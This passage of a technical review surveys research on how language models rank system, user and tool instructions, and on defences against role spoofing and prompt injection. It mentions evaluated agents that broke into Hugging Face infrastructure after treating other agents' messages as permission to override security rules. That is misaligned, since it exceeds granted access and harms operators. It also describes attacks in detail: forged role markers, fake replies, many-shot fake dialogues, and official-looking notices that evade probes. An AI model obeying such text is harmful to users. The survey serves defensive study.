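The conflict resistance measure keeps a general improvement in following instructions from looking like a better grasp of the hierarchy. After training on 9,544 examples, average conflict resistance rose by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B-it. The tests included safety rules, injections in tool output and six languages, although the training examples were all English text operations. Adding the examples to part of an existing NVIDIA training set raised the average by 18.0 and 10.5 points, respectively, compared with training on the NVIDIA data alone. Performance on tasks without conflicts changed by less than two points on average.

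The gains are large for such artificial examples and suggest that removing the link between content and rank helps. But the system message still comes first in every example, so position predicts rank perfectly. A model could learn to apply the first instruction to the text that follows, much as the Llama model came to rely on position. Chen and colleagues did not test attacks designed against their trained models, and their examples contain no forged messages.

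### Reasoning about the ranking

Another approach trains a model to think about the conflict before it answers. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) uses a training set of 7,192 examples called VerIH. Each example has a system message with a checkable requirement, such as highlighting at least eight sections, and a user message with a task. Claude 4 Sonnet rewrote half of the user messages to conflict with the requirement, for instance by asking for no special formatting. The model is prompted to consider how the two messages relate and to prefer the system message if they conflict. A script then rewards replies that meet the requirement.

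The researchers measured the result on IHEval, a 2025 benchmark that covers system messages, user messages, conversation history and tool output. Its tasks come in versions with and without a conflict, and scripts check the replies in the rule-following and safety tasks. The table shows scores on the versions with a conflict.

| Model | Reasoning only | With the prompt | With the prompt and training |
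|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32.1% | 34.3% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.8% | 46.5% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 47.8% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.1% | 91.0% | 92.5% |

Training made a large difference to the three older models. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the prompt alone added 20 points and training added only 1.5 more. The model could already apply the ranking, and prompting was mostly enough to get it to do so.

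Part of the gain in the older models came from following requirements better in general. When Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the same number of examples without any conflicts, its score still rose from 46.5 to 54.0 per cent, which is 7.5 of the 17 points that the full training added. The conflicts account for the rest. Reasoning also mattered. A version trained without it scored 45.3 per cent on tasks with conflicts and 57.0 per cent on tasks without them, where the full method scored 89.9 per cent.

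When messages conflicted, the trained Qwen3-8B discussed the relationship between them in 91.5 per cent of its reasoning, up from 68.1 per cent with the prompt alone. Injections from TensorTrust succeeded against it 32.6 per cent of the time, down from 49.1 per cent. But Phi-4-mini-reasoning became easier to attack on the same test, with the success rate rising from 39.5 to 57.9 per cent, while it also became much more helpful on legitimate requests.

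Reasoning lets the model consider who issued an instruction. However, VerIH rewards meeting the system message's requirement in both halves of the data. The requirement always comes first, and the user's message always contains the main task. A model could therefore earn the reward by finding the opening requirement and satisfying it, while still discussing roles in its reasoning.

According to Laddha and colleagues, IHEval never presents the same instructions in both orders or compares an instruction in its real role with the same text under a written label. A higher score could therefore reflect better use of position, role or wording.

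### Finding, ranking and acting on instructions

A wrong reply can also have causes unrelated to the ranking. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, NVIDIA, June 2026) divides failures into three kinds, based on the model's written reasoning. In an identification failure, the model overlooks or misstates a relevant instruction. In a resolution failure, it finds the instructions but gives priority to the wrong one. In a realisation failure, it decides correctly but writes a reply that doesn't follow its decision.

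One study took conflicts between system and user messages from IHEval and inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the two instructions. This moved the system's instruction further back in the conversation without changing the conflict. A language model then read the reasoning behind each wrong reply and classified the failure.

On tasks with formatting and wording rules, models generally failed more often in longer conversations. When no exchanges separated the two conflicting instructions, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly gave priority to the wrong one, but with more exchanges it increasingly overlooked the system's instruction altogether. On safety tasks, its failures came mainly from ranking the instructions wrongly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's came mainly from not acting on correct decisions. In one failure of the second kind, a user asked for the system's instructions as pseudocode.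 The model noted in its reasoning that a secret code must not appear in the reply, then included the secret code in the pseudocode.

Training on the instruction hierarchy would not directly help a model that overlooks an instruction or fails to carry out its own decision. This may be one reason gains vary so much between models and tests.

Gemma-4-31B-IT could identify a conflict between instructions but often failed to follow the higher-ranked one. Its system message allowed only English, and the user asked for the previous answer in French. The model kept to English 61.7 per cent of the time when one exchange separated the two messages, and never when eight did. Yet when asked whether the user's message conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, it answered correctly almost every time.

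Kariyappa and Suh used this ability as a safeguard by having the model check its input for conflicts, or review its draft, in a separate step. For Gemma-4-31B-IT, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3, the better of the two checks removed 81 to 99 per cent of failures on the rule-following tasks. Against an attacker that adjusted its messages, the checks reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.3 by at most 45 per cent. The checks also raised false alarms in some models. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed its drafts, it wrongly reported a conflict in 20.8 per cent of the safety examples that had none.

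For role spoofing, the most important distinction is between a model that attributes an instruction to the wrong source and one that attributes it correctly but applies the wrong ranking. Kariyappa and Suh count both as resolution failures, so a high rate of these failures doesn't show which error to work on. The paper also defines an unnoticed conflict as a resolution failure but scores it as an identification failure.

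The reasoning could help separate the two if the judge were also asked who the model believed had written each instruction. The answers would need checking against other evidence, such as role probes, because a model's written reasoning doesn't fully record how it reached its reply. Kariyappa and Suh treat it only as diagnostic evidence. The test cases would also have to include disguised senders, since a model is unlikely to confuse an openly labelled user with the system.

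### Learning the ranking without learning who holds each rank

A simple calculation shows why a better ranking can produce excellent test scores and still do little against impersonation. Suppose a web page contains an instruction that conflicts with the user's request. Let s be the share of cases in which the model recognises the page as the source, and r the share of those cases in which it then sides with the user. If the model always obeys when it mistakes the instruction for the user's latest message, then

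share of attacks resisted = s × r.

The figures below are invented. Training raises r from 60 to 95 per cent and leaves s unchanged.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Source always recognised (s = 100%) | 60% | 95% |
| Source recognised in 30% of cases | 18% | 28.5% |

Most tests of the hierarchy resemble the first row because their instructions openly come from a user or a tool, while a forged user message resembles the second. In the remaining 70 per cent of cases in the second row, the model follows the page because it classifies the page's text as the user's, and more training on the ranking can't correct that mistake.

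Hierarchy training can also raise s if the model loses reward for mistaking the sender. The attacker in IH-Challenge could write anything in a user's message, including imitations of the system, so some of the training probably had this effect. But a model can also avoid losing reward by learning what imitations usually look like. In the toy network of Edelman and colleagues, training against misleading content protected the network from that content but left it vulnerable to forged markers. The rise in IH-Challenge's impersonation score is compatible with either kind of learning.

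A message's rank can also be unclear when no one has forged anything. Chen and colleagues cite an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during an evaluation, broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure to look for information that might help with their tasks. Some had taken messages from other agents as permission to override security rules in their system messages. An agent in that position might know that another agent sent the message and be wrong only about what that agent was entitled to permit.

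*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that existing methods assign authority through a few role labels, such as system, user and tool, which developers fix during training. A message from a fellow agent may enter the context under any of the lower labels, depending on the software. The model can use that label to rank the message against others, but the label doesn't show whether the sender could grant any permission the message claims to give.

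## Whether a model can learn where a message really came from

A model can in principle learn to recognise which channel a text came through, because the software records the channel in the token sequence, but no model can always identify the author, because different people can produce exactly the same sequence. For example, a user may have written a paragraph or pasted it from a stranger's email, or someone else may have typed it using the user's password. Better training and new model designs can therefore help a model identify the channel, but some questions about the author require outside information.

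### How a small network reads the label

A model can learn which channel a message came through if the tokenizer keeps genuine markers out of message content and a network can find the right marker. Edelman and colleagues prove that the two-layer network described earlier can find it, even when a message contains forged labels.

The word "user" has the same vector in a genuine label as in the middle of a web page, so the first layer records whether each token directly follows a genuine START marker or an imitation.

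The second layer gives each earlier position j a score and reads the role at the position with the highest score. If the network relies only on labels, the score is

score(j) = κ × j + β × (n + s + η × f).

Here n is 1 if the token at position j is "user" or "tool", s is 1 if a genuine marker comes directly before it, and f is 1 if an imitation does. Each is 0 otherwise. The constant κ favours later positions, β favours labels, and η determines how much imitations count. Edelman and colleagues set β to 2κT, where T is the maximum length of the conversation, so that a forged label can't win merely by coming later.

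Suppose T is 256 and κ is 14, which makes β 7,168. The page about the bridge arrives under a genuine "tool" label at position 100, and its author has typed a false "user" label at position 180.

| Label | Only genuine markers count (η = 0) | Imitations also count (η = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine "tool", position 100 | 15,736 | 15,736 |
| Forged "user", position 180 | 9,688 | 16,856 |

The network reads the correct label, "tool", when η is 0 and the forged label when η is 1. Edelman and colleagues prove that setting η to 0 gives the correct label for every conversation of up to T tokens, whatever the attacker writes.

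The network can also use some evidence from content, provided the label has enough weight. If no word is more than 20 times as likely in one role's messages as in the other's, the proof guarantees the right answer when the label's weight, w in the earlier formula, is above about 0.86. Below that, the proof doesn't rule out words in a user's style outweighing a genuine "tool" label.

The proof assumes that typed text never becomes a genuine marker, which is false for much of the software that serves open models. The required weights also grow with the length of the conversation. For a million tokens, β would have to be about 60 million, so a real model would probably need another way to do the lookup.

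### What fine-tuning taught Qwen3.5-27B

The two fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-27B described earlier show how a model can learn to resist forgeries without learning this lookup. Training against misleading content helped only a little with imitation markers, and training against imitation markers did not help with misleading content.

The copies had learned more than the specific attacks they were trained on. Edelman and colleagues trained the copy that resisted imitation markers on four ways of forging a message and tested it on seven others, including Qwen's own format. They also changed the tasks and the wording of the question between training and testing.

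However, a model that looked up the latest genuine marker would have passed every test, because neither kind of attack alters the genuine markers. The copy trained on imitation markers failed every time on misleading content, so it can't have been doing this, at least in those cases. It may have learned to discount any text that follows something resembling a marker, which would explain both results.

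Edelman and colleagues did not train a copy on both kinds of attack together, and such a copy might do much better. They accept that developers may eliminate this type of role spoofing by adding such examples to training data, but they consider this solution brittle because the model could again learn a rule that works only for the attacks it has seen.

### A gap in the position numbers

A special token marks the role only once, at the start of a message that may be thousands of tokens long. Several researchers have tried to give the model a stronger signal by marking every token with its role. The software adds these marks from its own record of the conversation. They aren't text, so someone writing a web page can't type them.

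A model receives a position number with each token. Wang and colleagues leave a gap between the numbers of the system message and those of the user message, then fine-tune the model with the new numbering. If the system message and its markers occupy positions 0 to 8, the user message would normally start at 9. With a gap of 512, it starts at 521. The numbers within each message remain consecutive, so the model can still tell which word follows which.

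They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b-it on the harmless examples described earlier, without the added examples that swap the two messages. The table shows the share of attacks each model resisted.

| Attacks | Llama, usual numbering | Llama, with gap | Gemma, usual numbering | Gemma, with gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarising | 90% | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Gandalf, ignoring instructions | 86% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
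| Tensor Trust, extracting the prompt | 33% | 62% | 70% | 92% |
| Tensor Trust, gaining access | 33% | 37% | 37% | 50% |

The gap helped most against attempts to extract the prompt. It did little to stop Llama from granting access and made Llama slightly more vulnerable to one set of attacks. Better training data had a larger effect on Llama, since adding the swapped examples raised both Tensor Trust scores much further. The gap still helped after that by weakening the position shortcut described earlier.

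Wang and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the markers' vectors, but this changed Llama's Tensor Trust scores by no more than 2 points, so a more distinctive marker at the boundary was not enough. The gap only slightly reduced accuracy in ordinary use. When users simply supplied right or wrong passwords, Llama's accuracy was 96 per cent with a gap of 512, compared with 98 per cent without one.

These tests had one system message and one user message. A long conversation would need a gap at every change of role, and a gap shows only that the role has changed, not what the new role is.

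### Role embeddings

A role embedding is a vector that identifies a role and that the software adds to the vector of every token in that role's messages. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, use four of them, for system text, user text, third-party data and the model's own output:

input vector = token vector + role vector.

The word "must" then has one vector in the library's instructions and another on a web page, before the model processes any surrounding text. The model learns the role vectors during fine-tuning, along with its other weights.

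Wu and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-13B with attacks adapted from *StruQ* (2024), an earlier proposal to separate instructions from data with reserved markers and to filter those markers out of the data. One attack is a simple form of role spoofing, in which the injected text contains a fake reply to the user's request, then a fake label in plain words and a new instruction. The table shows how often the model resisted this attack on 208 test examples, with the injected text either at the end of the data, as in the training examples of attacks, or at both the beginning and the end.

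| Training examples | Place of the injected text | Plain-text labels | Reserved markers | Role embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless only | End | 4.8% | 7.2% | 40.4% |
| Harmless only | Both ends | 1.9% | 13.0% | 34.1% |
| Including attacks | End | 70.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Including attacks | Both ends | 85.6% | 91.4% | 99.5% |

Role embeddings made the largest difference when the model had never seen an attack. Even then, about 60 per cent of the impersonations succeeded, because the model had not learned to rely on the vector marking each injected token as third-party data. Training on attacks helped more. With that training, reserved markers alone were enough when the injected text appeared where the model had seen it before.

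The method did not noticeably change the quality of the model's ordinary answers. Wu and colleagues tested it only on single exchanges, using models with 8 and 13 billion parameters, and they report that it gives limited protection against attackers who adapt to the defence.

*Role embeddings* (Panickssery and Ackerman, 2025) tested the idea on another form of impersonation, in which a user message contains a made-up dialogue where an assistant repeatedly insults the user or answers harmful questions. The model tends to continue the pattern even though the dialogue's labels differ from its own, and more examples make this more likely. Ordinary fine-tuning makes the behaviour less likely overall but doesn't change how quickly its likelihood grows with the number of examples.

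Researchers added one vector to user tokens and another to assistant tokens in Llama 3, then fine-tuned the model on about 2,000 examples. Adding more examples to a fake dialogue then had less effect than it did after the same fine-tuning without the vectors. Adding the vectors again at nearly every layer worked better than adding them only at the input.

The stronger version also made the model worse at continuing sequences of numbers, a harmless task that likewise depends on learning from examples in the context. Panickssery and Ackerman present these as interim results, and they measured the probability the model assigned to particular replies, not how often an attack succeeded. They also warn that fine-tuning might teach a model to subtract the role vectors in an early layer and then process text as it did before. They suggest introducing the vectors at the start of instruction training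 to make better use of them.

### Rotated embeddings for data

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the vectors of data tokens instead of adding something to them. They divide each vector into pairs of values and turn every pair by 90 degrees:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …).

If a token's vector starts with (3, 1) in an instruction, it starts with (−1, 3) in an email. The rotation is fixed, so the model needs no new parameters, but it needs fine-tuning to learn what the rotation means.

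Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. They placed an unrelated instruction in the instruction part or the data part of the input. A model scored well if it carried out the instruction only when it appeared in the instruction part. Rotation raised the score by 12 to 44 points over ordinary models that had markers and a written explanation of the two parts.

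Resistance to attack also improved, but unevenly. The average attack success rate fell from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent on a benchmark with instructions hidden in emails, web pages and tables. For the attacks that Wu and colleagues had used, it fell from 45.6 to 28.1 per cent when the injection was at the end of the data. Resistance did not improve on one of the four tests in which a user tries to override the system's instructions.

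In a further experiment, Zverev and colleagues changed only the role signal on an injected instruction, giving its words the unrotated vectors that mark instructions. The model then carried out the injection almost twice as often. The words and their positions were the same, so the rotation affected which text the model obeyed. Researchers have not shown this as cleanly for the role signals inside ordinary models.

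Rotation also preserves the distinction between instructions and data better than an added vector does. In Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe could perfectly separate the two at the input with either method. In later layers, the probe's accuracy with role embeddings fell to about the level of an ordinary model, while its accuracy with rotation stayed the highest. This fits Panickssery and Ackerman's concern that a model may learn to remove an added vector.

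The two papers report different results for role embeddings. Both tested Llama 2 13B on the fake-reply attack after training it on harmless examples. With role embeddings, the model resisted 40 per cent of the time in Wu and colleagues' tests but less than 2 per cent of the time in Zverev and colleagues' version. The training data and settings differed, and neither paper shows which difference mattered. With rotation, the same model resisted about 38 per cent of the time, judging from its published average over four attacks. Llama 2 7B resisted about 9 per cent of the time.

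All these results depend on the software labelling the input correctly. In Zverev and colleagues' example, an email program labels the user's request as an instruction and the emails as data. This division is simple in a single exchange, which is all they tested, but much harder when a user's message contains both a request and someone else's text.

### A separate stream for each role

A more drastic change is to stop putting all messages into one sequence. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each role its own stream of tokens, like columns in a table. At each step, the model reads one row and can write the next token in every output column at once. Each stream has its own position numbers, starting from zero, and the software adds a learned vector specific to that stream to each of its tokens. A token can still draw on earlier tokens in all the streams, so the model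 can use a document's content while keeping it in a separate column.

The researchers trained two base models on the same harmless examples in both formats. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, so lower numbers are better.

| Attacks | Qwen2.5-7B, one stream | Qwen2.5-7B, separate streams | Qwen3-4B, one stream | Qwen3-4B, separate streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in data (StruQ) | 76.0% | 42.2% | 80.7% | 41.9% |
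| Tensor Trust | 75.6% | 54.8% | 74.6% | 47.1% |
| Gandalf | 97.6% | 96.2% | 98.8% | 95.7% |

Attacks became much less successful on the first two tests, but on Gandalf, where attackers try to obtain a secret password, nearly all still worked. The stream vectors are a kind of role embedding, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the separate columns. The format needs no markers between messages, so an attacker has no genuine marker to copy. A web page could still imitate a user's style, and the model would still have to learn to give the column more weight than the style.

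### Which designs researchers have tested against impersonation

Researchers have tested only some of these designs against forged senders.

| Design | Test against impersonation |
|---|---|
| Gap in position numbers | No separate result |
| Role embeddings, Wu and colleagues | Fake reply and fake label in plain words |
| Role embeddings, Panickssery and Ackerman | Fake dialogue with invented labels |
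| Rotated data vectors | Fake reply and fake label in plain words |
| Separate streams | No separate result |

The attacks in these tests were weaker than those that fooled GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. Edelman and colleagues point out that the papers on position gaps, role embeddings and separate streams did not test imitations of special tokens, and the fake labels in the rotation experiments were plain words. A direct test would combine imitation markers with text in the user's style and compare the results with those for requests from the real user.

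### Comparing the model's reading with the software's record

Software already knows the true role of every message, so it can also catch an impersonation that the model has missed. Edelman and colleagues use a role probe to estimate which role the model assigns to each token of a tool result. The software flags the result if the probe indicates that the model represents any part of it as coming from someone other than the tool. Because a single suspicious token is enough, an attacker can't hide an injection by surrounding it with ordinary text.

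The researchers tested the probes trained on random tokens on Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B. The attacks ranged from imitations of a user's style to complete forged messages, and the researchers counted only those that had fooled the model at least once in eight attempts. For both models, the probes could catch more than 99 per cent of these attacks without flagging any of about 2,150 clean runs and conversations. These probes did better than probes trained directly on examples of injections.

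In another test, the probes flagged none of 1,000 clean conversations, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the false-alarm rate extends to 0.4 per cent. At that rate, a service that handled a million tool results a day would have 4,000 false alarms. A harmless page that reproduces a chat transcript might cause a false alarm, because the model could read part of it as a user's words. Edelman and colleagues don't report attacks designed to evade the probes.

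The method can detect only injections that the model attributes to the wrong role. Suppose the page about the bridge contains a notice requiring all AI systems, under the council's digital policy, to add a certain link to their summaries. Nothing in the notice suggests that it came from the reader or the library. The probe and the software's record both label it "tool", so the method raises no alarm, even if the model adds the link because the notice looks official. Much deference to format could work this way, so a system would need another defence against it.

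For a closed model, only the developer can add such probes. According to Edelman and colleagues, Anthropic already uses linear probes to flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5.

### When the channel is right but the author is uncertain

Even a model that always identified the channel correctly could be wrong about the author. Suppose a user pastes a letter from their landlord into the chat, and the message ends with a request to send the landlord a copy of the user's lease. The user may have typed that request below the letter, or it may have been the letter's last line. The tokens are identical in both cases, so the model computes the same probabilities for its reply.

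If two messages with identical contexts come from different authors, no training can make the model right about both. If a share p of such messages has one origin and the rest have another, any guess based on the context alone will be wrong at least as often as the smaller of p and 1 − p. Suppose one in every 1,000 messages with the same context comes from a thief using a stolen account. The best guess is always that the owner wrote the message, which is right 99.9 per cent of the time but wrong in every case of theft.

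Shared files raise the same problem. Suppose twelve staff members can edit the library's rules file for its assistant, and a new rule about releasing borrowing records appears there. The file is in the right place, and the new rule matches the others in style. An edit history could show which account added the rule, but not whether someone else was using the account or whether its owner was allowed to add the rule.

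The context may still contain useful clues, such as an unusual request or a sudden change in style. Software can add more, for instance by recording which words a user typed and which they pasted. But people paste their own drafts and retype other people's words, so this record wouldn't prove where the text came from either.

### What a signature establishes

A digital signature can provide evidence from outside the text. It lets software check that a message came from the holder of a secret key and that nobody has changed it since. The software has to act on the result itself. If it only added a line to the context saying the signature was valid, an attacker could type the same line, and many models defer strongly to a source described as verified.

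*From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (2026) describes a system that separates the signed part of a request from everything else. The signed part contains templates for the actions that the model may take, including limits on their details. A gate outside the model blocks any action that doesn't fit a template, so unsigned text can't authorise anything, however official it looks. The paper proves that an attacker has only a negligible chance of getting a non-matching action past the gate, as long as the underlying cryptography is secure.

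The proof covers only which actions are possible, so the model could still choose an inappropriate one. For example, if a template lets the library's assistant email any member of staff, a web page could persuade the model to email the wrong person.

Authority can also grow by accident when one agent writes instructions for another. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) addresses this by giving each prompt a signature, a policy and a link to the prompt from which it came. A new prompt can add restrictions but never remove them:

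permissions(new prompt) ⊆ permissions(original prompt).

If the user allowed an agent only to read pages and draft a summary, no later prompt can give it permission to send email, even if a page has influenced that prompt. A later prompt could still lead the agent to write a misleading summary. The paper suggests that a language model could score how far each prompt has drifted from the user's original intention, but this would again depend on a model's judgement.

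In *Authenticated Workflows* (2026), every agent, tool and data source has its own key, and the software signs and verifies every call between them. A signature can prove that a result came from a browser tool, for example, but a browser tool that works correctly can still return a page that contains an injection, with a valid signature.

*CONTINUITY* (2026), a proposal for combining several security controls, notes that a valid signature does not establish, among other things, that the signer had authority for the step in question, that the chain of approvals began with someone entitled to start it, or that a permit is still current and unused. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, likewise argue that proof of identity or delegation may be necessary for authorisation but is not sufficient.

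A signature also identifies only the key that signed a message, so a thief who steals an unlocked laptop may be able to sign messages as its owner. A second confirmation on another device would make this harder, but the owner could still approve a fraudulent request by mistake.

Software can also indicate to the model what a user may see. In *sudoLLM*, Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues add a subtle signal of the user's access rights to each query, and train a model to give sensitive information only when the signal shows that the user is authorised. This moves the decision about access rights from the model to the login system, but the method still depends on the right person being logged in and on the model following the signal.

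### Limiting what untrusted text can trigger

Another approach limits what can happen if a model is fooled. The best-known example is CaMeL, a 2025 system that controls how data can move through an agent's actions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a paper on adapting it for companies, explains that CaMeL expresses the agent's plan in a restricted form of Python. As the plan runs, a layer outside the model checks each tool call against rules about where the data came from. The model needs no retraining.

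Suppose the reader asks the assistant to summarise the page about the bridge and email the summary to a friend, whose address is in the request. A rule could allow the email only if the address came from the reader. If text on the page leads the model to substitute an address from the page, the software would block the email, however the page is formatted.

Such a rule would also catch some attacks that leave the user's task in place but change one detail, like those Russinovich found. A simple list of permitted tools would not catch them, because sending email is part of the user's task. *Operationalizing CaMeL* makes the same point about conventional sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach. If a sandbox permits email, an injection can still send private data in a plausible message.

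The protection depends on the rules and on how reliably the software tracks each piece of data. According to the paper, some features of Python make it difficult to analyse a plan before it runs, which prevents strong guarantees about where information can go. The rules also don't check whether permitted content is true. A page could put a false closing date for the bridge into the summary, and the email would still carry it to the intended friend.

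Useful tasks often require untrusted text to influence an action. If the reader asks the assistant to write to the organiser named on the page, the address has to come from the page. The software could ask the reader to confirm it, but the reader may not know the right address. And if the reader pastes an address from a fraudulent letter, software that treats the reader's messages as trusted will accept it.
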